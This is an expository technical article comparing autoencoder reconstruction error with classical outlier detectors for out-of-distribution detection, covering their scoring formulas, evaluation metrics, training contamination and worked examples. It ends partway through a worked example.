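# Autoencoder reconstruction error and classical outlier detectors for finding out-of-distribution inputs

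## Unusual inputs and how their detectors are graded

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. It belongs to the older and wider field of anomaly detection, which is used to find unusual card payments, logins, machine behaviour and patient records. Most of these methods build a model of normal data, score each new input by how badly it fits, and raise an alarm when the score is high. An autoencoder is a kind of neural network that compresses an input to a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. The error in the rebuilt copy is the score. Older detectors such as the isolation forest, the local outlier factor (LOF), the elliptic envelope and the one-class support vector machine (SVM) instead score an input by its position relative to the normal data.

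*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained to recognise certain skin lesions that is shown, in a clinic, a picture of some other skin condition or of skin with no lesion. An ordinary classifier can only output one of the lesions it was trained on. Its confidence is not a reliable sign that the picture is unfamiliar, because neural networks often assign high confidence to inputs from outside their training classes (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*). A separate detector could pass the picture to a doctor.

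### Out-of-distribution inputs, anomalies and novelties

Researchers use several terms for unusual inputs, and use them inconsistently. An anomaly, in the broadest sense, is any input that the detector should flag. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A novelty comes from a new region of a normal distribution that is itself changing. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, illustrate the differences with a detector whose normal data are cats. A dog comes from a different distribution. A newly bred kind of cat is a novelty, and the model should be updated in response. A LaPerm, a rare but existing breed, is an improbable draw from the normal distribution.

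All of these animals lie where normal data are sparse, so the same methods can find them, and Ruff and colleagues call them all anomalies. The distinction still matters for grading a detector. Flagging the LaPerm is a mistake if the detector is meant to keep out other species, but correct if it is meant to find rare specimens. For classifiers, Yang and colleagues report that most OOD research counts an input as out-of-distribution only when its true label is outside the training classes. By that standard, a pencil sketch of a cat is in-distribution for a classifier of cat photographs, even if its pixels are unusual.

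### Types of anomaly

A chart of readings from a pump might show motor speed on the horizontal axis and electric current on the vertical one. The idling pump produces a small, tight clump of readings at the lower left. The running pump produces a large, loose cloud at the upper right that slopes upward because a faster motor draws more current.

A global anomaly lies far from both groups, for example at a speed and a current well beyond anything on record. A local anomaly lies just outside the tight idle clump, at a distance from the nearest reading that is large for the clump but would be normal in the loose cloud. A dependency anomaly breaks the relation between the features, for example by combining a speed near the top of its running range with a current near the bottom of its own, an unusual pair of common values. Clustered anomalies form a group of their own, as when a faulty sensor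 reports almost the same wrong pair of values fifty times. If those fifty readings are in the training data, each has close neighbours, so a detector can mistake it for normal, an effect known as masking.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2024) also distinguishes peripheral anomalies from enclosed ones. A peripheral anomaly has at least one feature below the normal minimum or above the normal maximum, such as a current higher than the pump has ever drawn. An enclosed anomaly is surrounded by normal data; on the pump's chart, it would lie in the gap between the idle clump and the running cloud. These properties can overlap, so one reading can be both global and peripheral.

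Experiments need recipes for making each type, and the recipes are looser than the names. The most widely used come from Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, a benchmark of 30 detectors on 57 data sets. They fit a statistical model to the normal part of a real data set and then distort it:

- For local anomalies they multiply the covariance by 5, which scatters points about 2.2 times as widely around the same centres.
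- For global anomalies they draw each feature uniformly between 1.1 times its minimum and 1.1 times its maximum.
- For dependency anomalies they draw the features independently of one another.
- For clustered anomalies they multiply the mean by 5, which moves whole groups of points away from the normal data.

Many of the local anomalies land among normal points, where no detector can tell them apart. The global anomalies also often fall within the range of normal values. With two features whose ranges each include negative and positive values, about 83% of the global anomalies are within the normal range on both.

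### The autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input *x* with *n* features into a latent code of *d* numbers, and a decoder, which turns that code back into *n* features to give the rebuilt input *x̂*. Designers usually set *d*, the latent dimension, well below *n*, because a network with a large enough code could copy its input. Training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt inputs as close as possible to the originals, usually by minimizing the mean squared difference between them. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) compares latent dimensions on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. With 8 latent values, a 4 is rebuilt as a 9. With 16, almost all the rebuilt digits are legible, and with 64 they are much closer to the originals.

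To detect anomalies, an engineer trains the network on data that are mostly or entirely normal and then computes the reconstruction error of each new input:

*s(x)* = (1/*n*) · [(*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *x̂*ₙ)²]

The assumption is that a short code has room only for the regularities of the training data, so an input without those regularities should come back distorted. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this assumption can fail even far from all training data. If the latent dimension is too small, the autoencoder also reconstructs normal inputs poorly, and their errors overlap with those of anomalies. If the dimension is too large, the autoencoder may reconstruct anomalies well too.

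### From a score to an alarm

A detector raises an alarm when an input's score exceeds a threshold. One simple rule, which needs no examples of anomalies, is to set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of normal inputs held out from training. The false-positive rate, which is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm, will then be about 5% on later inputs, provided that normal behaviour stays the same. The rule does not guarantee any level of recall, which is the share of anomalies that raise an alarm.

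A detector's recall at one threshold can vary widely between sets of unusual inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector that works on the outputs of an image classifier, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The threshold gave a 5% false-positive rate on such photographs. ODIN flagged 95.7% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, another general collection, and 88.6% of those from LSUN, a collection of scenes. It flagged only 49.1% of those from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

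A detector with good recall can still produce mostly false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are anomalies, a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate catches 80 of the 100 anomalies but also flags 495 of the 9,900 normal inputs. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 80 out of 575, or 14%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.5% at the same recall would reduce the false alarms to about 50 and raise precision to 62%.

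Two common measures avoid the choice of a threshold by summarising all of them:

- AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.
- Average precision follows the ranking from the top, takes the precision at each anomaly it reaches, and averages these values.

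Suppose two of ten inputs are anomalies, and they have the highest and third-highest scores. The anomaly scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs of an anomaly and a normal input, so AUROC is 0.94. Precision is 1 at the first anomaly and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on how rare the anomalies are. A random ranking has an average precision of about 0.01 when 1% of the inputs are anomalies.

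A third measure, the false-positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies. Lower is better. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that some researchers use the same name for a different measure. These researchers treat normal inputs as the positive class, so they report the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. A value of 20% can therefore mean either that the detector flags a fifth of the normal inputs or that it misses a fifth of the anomalies.

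Two detectors with the same AUROC are not necessarily equally useful. In an invented example, detector A gives 80% of the anomalies a higher score than any normal input, and scores the other 20% exactly as if they were normal. Detector B scores every anomaly above 80% of the normal inputs, but cannot separate the anomalies from the remaining 20%. Both have an AUROC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
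|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 81% | 25% |
| False-positive rate at 95% recall | 75% | 19% |
| Average precision, 1% anomalies | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Detector A suits an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, while B suits one who must catch nearly every anomaly and can check a fifth of the normal inputs. Most monitoring is closer to the first case because normal inputs far outnumber anomalies. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) raises this as a concern about AUROC. Some contests have changed their grading accordingly. *Description and Discussion on DCASE2020 Challenge Task2* (2020), which describes a contest in detecting faulty machines by their sound, compares a system with frequent false alerts to the boy who cried wolf. The contest graded entries on AUROC and also on the part of the ROC curve where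 the false-positive rate is below 10%.

### Clean and contaminated training

All of these measures also depend on what the training data contain. Clean training uses only normal inputs, while contaminated training uses data that include unlabeled anomalies. The contamination rate is the share of the data that is anomalous. The usual names for these settings are confusing because Bouman and Heskes call training on normal data alone "semi-supervised", while Ruff and colleagues use that word for data in which some inputs carry labels. Ruff and colleagues also point out that engineers can rarely be sure their training data are entirely normal, because a machine may have begun to fail unnoticed while they were recording it.

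Contamination changes the scores, because an anomaly in the training data makes similar anomalies look normal later. It can also move the threshold. For example, if 6% of the supposedly normal inputs used to set a 95th-percentile threshold are anomalies, and the detector ranks them all at the top, the threshold falls among the anomalies. The detector then misses one anomaly in six, even though its ranking is perfect.

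Contaminated training data lowers some detectors' accuracy much more than others', so it can reverse a ranking obtained with clean data. Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, ran the same detectors in both settings on the 47 classical tabular data sets of ADBench. With clean training data, LOF had a mean AUROC of 0.829 and the isolation forest 0.796. With contaminated data, LOF fell to 0.654 and the isolation forest to 0.764. The one-class SVM fell from 0.756 to 0.701.

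Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how contaminated training data affects detectors. Their data came from a water-treatment testbed and covered both normal operation and staged attacks. They added attack readings to the normal training data but left the threshold-setting and test data unchanged. Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When they added randomly chosen attack readings equal to 1% of the training data, LOF's F1 fell from 0.876 to about 0.398. The isolation forest's F1 started lower, at 0.733, but did not fall in any of their tests. An autoencoder's F1 declined gradually, from 0.867 on clean data to about 0.566 when the added readings reached 10%.

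LOF's collapse is probably steeper here than it would be in a working plant. Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random, so an attack reading in the training data could come from almost the same moment of the same attack as one in the test data. LOF, which compares each input with its nearest neighbours, would then find a near-copy of the test reading among its "normal" examples. A new kind of attack would have no such copy.

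## How the four classical detectors score an input

LOF and the isolation forest gave different results on the same attack readings because they measure different things. LOF compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, while an isolation forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate the point from the rest. The elliptic envelope measures a point's distance from a centre, and the one-class SVM draws a boundary around the training data.

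### Isolation forest

*Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) proposes separating anomalies directly, whereas most detectors first describe normal data and then look for departures from that description. Anomalies are rare and different from other points, so a few random cuts should leave one alone in its own region. In an example from the paper, reproduced in University of Bucharest slides, a normal point takes 12 cuts to isolate and an anomaly takes 4.

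The forest is a collection of trees, each of which records one series of random cuts. Growing a tree takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of *ψ* training points.
2. Pick one feature at random, and a split value at random between the sample's lowest and highest values of that feature.
3. Send the points below the split value to the left branch and the others to the right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each branch until it holds a single point or the tree reaches its depth limit, usually log₂ *ψ* rounded up.

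MathWorks, the maker of Matlab, uses 256 points per tree and 100 trees by default. The depth limit is then 8.

To score an input, the detector runs it down every tree and counts the splits on the way. This count is the path length *h(x)*. If the path ends in a branch where the depth limit left *m* points together, the detector adds *c(m)*, an estimate of the further splits needed to separate them. It then averages the path lengths over all trees, written E[*h(x)*], and converts the average to a score:

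*s(x)* = 2^(−E[*h(x)*] / *c(ψ)*), where *c(ψ)* = 2*H*(*ψ* − 1) − 2(*ψ* − 1)/*ψ* and *H(i)* ≈ ln *i* + 0.577

The divisor *c(ψ)* is the average path length expected in a random tree of *ψ* points, about 10.2 for 256 points. With 256 points, an input with an average path of 10.2 scores 0.5, one with a path of 4 scores 0.76, and one with a path of 12 scores 0.44.

With the default settings, scoring an input takes at most 100 × 8 = 800 comparisons, however large the training set was. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, list linear running time and low memory use among the method's main advantages.

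The small samples also reduce masking. If 50 of the 10,000 training readings come from the faulty sensor, a tree grown on all 10,000 would need many splits to separate those 50 from one another, so their paths would be long. A sample of 256 contains only 1.3 of them on average, and one or two are easy to isolate. Sampling cannot help if a fifth of the readings are faulty, because each sample will then contain about 51 of them.

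An isolation forest draws its split values from within the range of the training sample, so moving an input further outside that range does not raise its score. A reading with twice the highest current in the training sample follows the same path through every tree as an otherwise identical reading at that maximum. This matters little where normal data are sparse near their edges, because even the outermost training points are then easy to isolate.

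A more serious weakness is that the forest can miss dependency anomalies, because each split uses a single feature and a dependency anomaly has a common value on every feature. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, trained a forest on points scattered along a sine wave. The forest treated the wave as one rectangular block and gave low scores to empty places between two crests. Another forest, trained on two round clusters centred on (0, 10) and (10, 0), gave low scores around (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were no data. Horizontal and vertical cuts through the two clusters cross at these empty corners, so a point there has a long path. Hariri and colleagues call such areas "ghost" clusters.

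### The extended isolation forest

Hariri and colleagues address this by cutting at random angles. At each split, the extended isolation forest draws a random direction *v*, with each component from a standard normal distribution, and a random point *q* within the range of the data in the branch. It sends an input *x* left if (*x* − *q*) · *v* ≤ 0 and right otherwise. The rest of the algorithm, including the score, stays the same.

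Hariri and colleagues trained both versions on 2,000 artificial points and then added 200 anomalies. AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.999 for a single cluster, from 0.869 to 0.999 for two clusters and from 0.809 to 0.924 for the sine wave. The gain on the sine wave was less useful than it looks, because the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision, rose only from 0.430 to 0.504.

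The gains on real data were smaller. AUROC rose from 0.888 to 0.915 on heart measurements (Cardio), from 0.714 to 0.778 on satellite data, and from 0.859 to 0.862 on mammography data. Hariri and colleagues also report a large gain on forest-cover data, but all four values match those for the sine wave, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

Oblique cuts have drawbacks. They mix features, so the result depends on each feature's units, whereas rescaling a feature does not affect the standard forest. Hariri and colleagues expect the standard forest to do best when nearly all the variation is in one feature. Kang and Kim (2025), in *Robust Isolation Forest Using Soft Sparse Random Projection and Valley Emphasis Method*, point out that an oblique cut can miss the data altogether and create an empty branch.

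Another remedy is to rotate the data randomly before growing each tree, then cut along the axes as usual. Hariri and colleagues tried this but preferred oblique cuts, because each rotated tree still has the old bias and the forest only averages it out. Kiani (2025), however, reports that random rotations gave better results than both the standard and extended forests on artificial and real data.

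### Local outlier factor

LOF is designed to find local anomalies. In *LOF* (2000), Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues describe a point just outside a dense cluster of 100 points, in data that also contain a loose cluster of 400. No single distance threshold can flag that point without also flagging the whole loose cluster.

Their solution is to compare each point with its own surroundings. The only setting is *k*, the number of neighbours, which they call MinPts. The score of a point *x* takes four steps:

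1. Find the *k*-distance of every point, which is the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour.
2. For each neighbour *o* of *x*, compute the reachability distance. This is the ordinary distance between *x* and *o*, or the *k*-distance of *o* if that is larger: reach(*x*, *o*) = max{*k*-distance(*o*), *d*(*x*, *o*)}.
3. Average the reachability distances from *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours and take the inverse. The result is the local reachability density, lrd(*x*).
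4. Divide the average density of the neighbours by the density of *x*: LOF(*x*) = mean of lrd(*o*) / lrd(*x*).

The reachability distance in step 2 smooths out chance differences between points that are very close together. Deep inside a cluster, a point and its neighbours have similar densities, so LOF is close to 1. A LOF of 3 means the neighbours' surroundings are on average three times as dense as the point's.

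An anomaly's LOF score can be slightly or far above 1, depending on the data. Breunig and colleagues applied LOF to 375 players in the German football league, using games played, goals per game and position. The league's top scorer had the highest LOF, 1.87, and a goalkeeper with seven goals came third with 1.67. On ice-hockey data, the highest LOF in one test was 6.0. A threshold that suits one data set therefore can't be assumed to suit another.

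Breunig and colleagues recommend a *k* of at least 10, because with fewer neighbours some points in uniform data score well above 1 by chance. Values from 10 to 20 worked well on most of their data sets. Because LOF can rise and fall unpredictably with *k*, they suggest computing it for a range of values and keeping each point's maximum score.

The choice of *k* also determines which clustered anomalies LOF can find. If 50 faulty pump readings form a tight group in the training data and *k* is 20, the 20 nearest neighbours of each faulty reading are also faulty. They are all equally dense, so LOF is about 1. At *k* = 50, each faulty reading has only 49 other faulty readings near it, so its neighbourhood must include one normal reading.

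Even then the score rises slowly. Suppose the group lies 20 times as far from the normal readings as the normal readings lie from one another. At *k* = 50, every faulty reading has a reachability distance of about 20 to all its neighbours. Its 49 faulty neighbours therefore have the same low density as it does and contribute ratios of 1, while its one normal neighbour contributes a ratio of 20. LOF is (49 × 1 + 1 × 20) / 50 = 1.4. At *k* = 60 there are 11 normal neighbours, and LOF reaches (49 × 1 + 11 × 20) / 60 = 4.5.

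Breunig and colleagues show the same effect with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The group of 10 stands out for *k* between 10 and 35. The group of 35 stands out only from *k* = 45, because its nearest outside neighbours are the group of 10, which are just as isolated. Clean training data removes the problem, because a new faulty reading then has only normal neighbours.

If a point has at least *k* exact copies, its average reachability distance is zero and its density is infinite. To avoid this, Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions.

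Finding neighbours takes most of LOF's computing time. With few features, a search index keeps the total work for *N* training points roughly proportional to *N* log *N*. In Breunig and colleagues' timings, the index worked very well with 2 and 5 features but worse with 10 and 20. In very high dimensions, the detector must compare every pair of points, so doubling the data quadruples the work. LOF must also keep the training data to score new inputs, whereas an isolation forest needs only its trees.

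A simpler relative of LOF scores each point by the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, without comparing densities. Benchmarks often use this score as a baseline. It works well for global anomalies but less well when density varies across the data, which is the problem LOF was meant to solve.

### Elliptic envelope

The elliptic envelope fits a single ellipse to the bulk of the data and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre:

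*d(x)* = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *μ* is the mean and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The formula measures distance relative to the data's spread in each direction, so changing a feature's units doesn't change the distance.

Because the covariance matrix includes correlations, the elliptic envelope can find dependency anomalies that an isolation forest tends to miss. Suppose a running pump's speed and current have a correlation of 0.95. A reading 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both features has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5, but the distance rises to 9.5 if the current is instead 1.5 standard deviations below its mean. This works only when the features are related roughly linearly, because an ellipse cannot fit a curved relation closely.

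It is difficult to estimate *μ* and *Σ* from data that contain anomalies. The anomalies pull the ordinary mean towards themselves and inflate the covariance, so the ellipse grows until it contains them. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) illustrates this with 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances flagged none of the wines, but seven clearly stood out when the distances used robust estimates of *μ* and *Σ*.

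The robust estimates come from the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). It looks for the *h* points out of *N* whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, that is, the points that fit into the most compact ellipse. Their mean estimates *μ*, and their covariance, multiplied by a correction factor, estimates *Σ*. The user sets *h* between *N*/2 and *N*.

Trying every subset is impossible for all but tiny data sets. Even 25 points contain 4,457,400 subsets of 14. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen (1999), in *A fast algorithm for the minimum covariance determinant estimator*, introduced a search, FastMCD, that usually finds a good subset quickly:

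1. Draw a few points at random, one more than the number of features, and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of every point in the data and keep the *h* closest.
3. Recompute the mean and covariance from these *h* points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the determinant stops falling.

Each repetition lowers the determinant or leaves it unchanged, but the search can stop at a subset that isn't the best. FastMCD therefore makes many random starts, runs two repetitions from each, and continues only with the ten best. Starting from very few points makes it more likely that some starts contain no anomalies. If 20% of the data are anomalous, three random points are all normal 51% of the time, compared with 4% for 14 points.

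Earlier algorithms could handle only a few hundred points with a few features. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen applied theirs to 677 products with 9 features from a Philips production line and to 137,256 astronomical objects with 27 features.

A low *h* resists more contamination but leaves out more normal data. With *h* at half of *N* and two features, the MCD's variance estimates are only 6% as efficient as the ordinary ones on clean Gaussian data, so they need about 17 times as many points to be equally precise. Software usually adds a final step that discards points beyond a cutoff and re-estimates the mean and covariance from the rest. According to Hubert and colleagues, this step raises the efficiency to 45.5%.

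The Mahalanobis detector usually flags points whose squared distance exceeds the 97.5th percentile of the chi-squared distribution, which squared distances follow when the data are Gaussian. With two features, this means a distance above 2.72. In theory, 2.5% of normal points exceed the cutoff, but Hubert and colleagues warn that it often flags too many. Setting the cutoff at a percentile of the scores of held-out normal inputs avoids the Gaussian assumption.

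The MCD needs more than two training points per feature, because the covariance of *h* points has a determinant of zero unless *h* is larger than the number of features. Hubert and colleagues advise more than five points per feature. For images with 784 pixels, that means at least 3,921 images to estimate 307,720 variances and covariances. Even then, a pixel that is black in every image would make the determinant zero. Hubert and colleagues describe a regularised version of the MCD for such high-dimensional data.

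More data does not help if the normal points do not form a single ellipse. If they form two clusters, the search may fit the ellipse to one and treat the other as anomalous, or stretch the ellipse over both. The centre of a stretched ellipse can lie in the empty gap between the clusters, so an anomaly there receives the lowest score.

### One-class SVM

A one-class SVM can fit normal data of almost any shape. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) aim to find a simple region that a new normal point will fall outside with at most a chosen probability. This avoids the harder problem of estimating the data's density everywhere.

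The method measures the similarity of two points with a kernel, usually the Gaussian kernel *K*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / *s*²). The similarity is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the kernel width *s*. The kernel places every point on a sphere in a space with very many dimensions, where similar points lie close together. The SVM then finds a hyperplane, a flat surface that separates most of the training points from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. In the original feature space, this surface becomes a curved boundary, which can have several separate pieces.

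Training gives each of the *N* points a weight *α*ᵢ by minimising

½ ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ *α*ᵢ *α*ⱼ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ *α*ᵢ ≤ 1/(*νN*) and ∑ᵢ *α*ᵢ = 1

The decision value of a new input is its weighted similarity to the training data minus the boundary level *ρ*:

*f(x)* = ∑ᵢ *α*ᵢ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) − *ρ*

The value of *f(x)* is positive for inputs inside the boundary and negative for inputs outside it. The anomaly score is −*f(x)*. Only training points with a weight above zero, called support vectors, affect *f(x)*.

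The setting *ν*, between 0 and 1, sets the maximum fraction of training points outside the boundary and the minimum fraction that are support vectors. *One-Class SVM and Boundary-Based Anomaly Detection*, an online textbook chapter, explains that every training point outside the boundary has the maximum weight of 1/(*νN*). The weights add up to 1, so at most *νN* points can lie outside. Because no weight can exceed 1/(*νN*), at least *νN* points must have nonzero weight, which makes them support vectors. With *ν* = 0.05, at most 5% of the training points lie outside the boundary and at least 5% are support vectors.

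The limit on outside points can be a problem with contaminated training data. If 10% of the training points are anomalies and *ν* is 0.05, at least half of the anomalies must lie inside or on the boundary. A higher *ν* would allow the SVM to exclude more of them, but the SVM could also exclude normal points.

The kernel width is harder to interpret. If it is too small, the boundary shrinks to small regions around individual training points, and the detector flags new normal inputs that fall between them. If it is too large, the boundary becomes smooth and wide enough to enclose anomalies near the data. Without labelled anomalies, an engineer cannot measure which width gives the best recall. The same width also applies to the whole data set, so it may not suit clusters with different densities. As with LOF, features must be on comparable scales because the kernel depends on ordinary distances.

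Training on large data sets takes a lot of computation. The table of similarities between 100,000 training points has 10 billion entries, or about 80 gigabytes at 8 bytes each, although software can avoid storing it all at once. Scoring a new input requires one kernel calculation per support vector. With 10,000 training points and *ν* = 0.05, there are at least 500 of these calculations per input.

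### A worked example with two clusters

A simplified version of the pump's chart, in arbitrary units, shows how these differences affect a ranking. The training data are 25 normal readings:

- The idle clump has 16 readings in a square grid, with speed and current each taking the values 0, 1, 2 and 3.
- The running cloud has 9 readings in a wider grid, with speed and current each taking the values 40, 50 and 60.

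Two new readings arrive. The near point, at (7, 1), is 4 units from the idle clump. The far point, at (90, 50), is 30 units from the running cloud and much further from the idle clump.

The LOF calculation uses *k* = 3 to keep the arithmetic short, although Breunig and colleagues recommend a higher value. The near point's three nearest neighbours are (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 2), at distances of 4, 4.12 and 4.12. These are larger than the neighbours' *k*-distances, so they are also the reachability distances. They average 4.08, so the near point's density is 1/4.08 = 0.245. Each of the three neighbours has reachability distances of 1, 1 and 1.41 to its own neighbours. These average 1.14, so each neighbour's density is 0.879. The near point's LOF is 0.879 / 0.245 = 3.59.

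The far point's nearest neighbours are (60, 50), (60, 40) and (60, 60), at distances of 30, 31.6 and 31.6. Its density is 1/31.1 = 0.0322. The neighbours have densities of 0.0784, 0.0879 and 0.0879, which average 0.0847. The far point's LOF is 0.0847 / 0.0322 = 2.63. No normal reading scores above 1.17, so LOF flags both points, but it gives the near point the higher score.

The table compares these results with those of three other methods. The elliptic-envelope column omits the MCD's small final correction factor. The SVM column gives each reading's weighted similarity to the training data as a multiple of the boundary level *ρ*, so readings with values below 1 lie outside the boundary. The SVM uses *ν* = 0.1 and a kernel width of 10.

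| Reading | Distance to third neighbour | LOF | Elliptic envelope distance | SVM similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle clump | 1.0–1.4 | 0.94–1.05 | 0.6–1.9 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Running cloud | 10.0–14.1 | 0.78–1.17 | 49–74 | 1.00 |
| Near point | 4.1 | 3.59 | 4.9 | 0.78 |
| Far point | 31.6 | 2.63 | 90 | 0.00 |

The distance to the third neighbour is largest for the far point, but it is smaller for the near point than for any of the nine normal running readings, so any threshold low enough to flag the near point would also flag all nine.

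The elliptic envelope also ranks the far point first, but for a different reason. With *h* = 14, the most compact subset lies entirely within the idle clump, and the final ellipse covers only that clump. Both new points exceed the cutoff of 2.72, but so does every running reading. Using the ordinary mean and covariance of all 25 readings would stretch the ellipse over both clusters. The near point's distance would then be only 1.1, less than the 1.3 of a reading at the centre of the running cloud, while the far point's distance would still be high, at 6.1.

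An isolation forest trained on the 25 normal readings misses both points. No split on speed can be above 60, so the far point follows the same path as the normal reading (60, 50) in every tree and gets the same score. The near point follows the same path as the idle reading (3, 1) in about 95% of trees. They take different paths only if a split on speed falls between 3 and 7 while the tree is still separating the clusters.

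The forest does better on the far point if both points are in the training data. The first split then isolates the far point in one tree out of six, and isolating it takes about three splits on average, fewer than for any other reading. The near point takes between four and five, about as many as the readings at the corners of the running cloud, so it still does not stand out.

The one-class SVM's ranking depends on the kernel width. With a width of 10, which suits the running cloud, the far point has almost no similarity to the training data, and the near point falls slightly outside the boundary, with a value of 0.78. A reading at (65, 50), only half a grid step beyond the running cloud, has a lower value of 0.70, so the SVM ranks it as more unusual than the near point. A width of 1 suits the idle clump and puts the near point clearly outside the boundary. But a new running reading at (45,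 50), in the middle of the normal range, then also has almost no similarity to any training reading, so it gets almost the same score as the near and far points.

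## What theory says about reconstruction error

The pump example left out the autoencoder because nobody can predict a typical neural network's scores without training it. A linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply and add, is an exception. Its best solution matches that of principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method, so its reconstruction errors follow from simple geometry.

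### Linear autoencoders and principal component analysis

In PCA, the first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. PCA compresses an input from *n* features to *d* numbers by recording its coordinates along the first *d* components. Turning these numbers back into *n* features gives the point closest to the input in a flat subspace, which is a line for *d* = 1 and a plane for *d* = 2.

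A linear autoencoder can't achieve a lower total squared reconstruction error on the training data than PCA. Its decoder's outputs all lie in a flat subspace of at most *d* dimensions, and PCA already finds the one with the smallest total squared distance from the data. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, showed that nonlinear hidden units don't help if the network has only one hidden layer and a linear output, because the output still lies in a flat subspace. The decoder needs a nonlinear layer of its own to produce a curved surface.

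Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, described the linear network's whole error surface. The PCA solution is its only minimum, and every other point with a zero gradient is a saddle point, so training cannot settle in a worse minimum. The weights are not unique, because the encoder can mix the latent values in any way the decoder can undo, but the subspace is always the same. The squared error on a new input, before averaging over features, is its squared distance from that subspace.

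With this, we can add a linear autoencoder to the pump example. The 25 training readings vary in the same way on speed and current, so the first principal component is the diagonal line where the two are equal. With one latent value, the reconstruction error of a reading is (speed − current)²/4. The far point at (90, 50) has an error of 400, well above the largest normal error of 100. The near point at (7, 1) has an error of 9, which is less than the errors of six normal running readings. A reading at (25, 25), in the empty gap between the clusters, and a reading at (500, 500) both have an error of zero.

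### Distance inside and outside the subspace

Let *t*ⱼ be an input's coordinate along the *j*-th principal component, measured from the mean *μ*, and let *λ*ⱼ be the variance of the training data in that direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the input's squared distance from the mean has two parts:

‖*x* − *μ*‖² = (sum of *t*ⱼ² for *j* ≤ *d*) + (sum of *t*ⱼ² for *j* > *d*)

The left-hand sum is the part inside the subspace, and the right-hand sum is the part outside it. Reconstruction error uses only the outside part, whereas the Mahalanobis distance behind the elliptic envelope uses both:

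- Reconstruction error = (1/*n*) · (sum of *t*ⱼ² for *j* > *d*)
- Squared Mahalanobis distance = sum of *t*ⱼ²/*λ*ⱼ for all *j*

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, reconstruction error does not divide each term by its variance on normal data, so ordinary variation in one direction can hide a small but very unusual deviation in another.

The same split applies to nonlinear autoencoders, whose decoders produce a curved surface, called the learned manifold, instead of a flat subspace. An on-manifold anomaly lies on this surface but away from the training data, like the pump reading at (500, 500). An off-manifold anomaly lies away from the surface.

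### A worked example with three variances

Suppose normal inputs have three independent Gaussian features with a mean of zero and standard deviations of 3, 1 and 0.1. Anomaly A is a normal input with 15 added to the first feature, and anomaly B is a normal input with 0.5 added to the third. Each shift is five standard deviations of the feature it changes. The principal components are the three features in order, and each detector's threshold allows 5% false positives.

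| Detector | Recall for A | Recall for B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear autoencoder, no latent values | 99.9% | 5.1% |
| Linear autoencoder, 1 latent value | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Linear autoencoder, 2 latent values | 5.0% | 99.9% |
| Linear autoencoder, 3 latent values | no ranking | no ranking |
| Elliptic envelope | 99.3% | 99.3% |

With no latent values, the autoencoder always outputs the mean, so its error is the plain distance from the mean. This error detects A but not B, because B's shift is tiny compared with the normal variation of the first feature.

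With one latent value, the autoencoder rebuilds the first feature perfectly, including A's shift. A therefore has the same errors as normal inputs, so its recall equals the false-positive rate. Recall is only slightly higher for B, because B's shift adds only about 0.25 to *x*₂² + *x*₃², and the threshold for this sum is 3.85. Almost all of that threshold comes from normal variation in the second feature.

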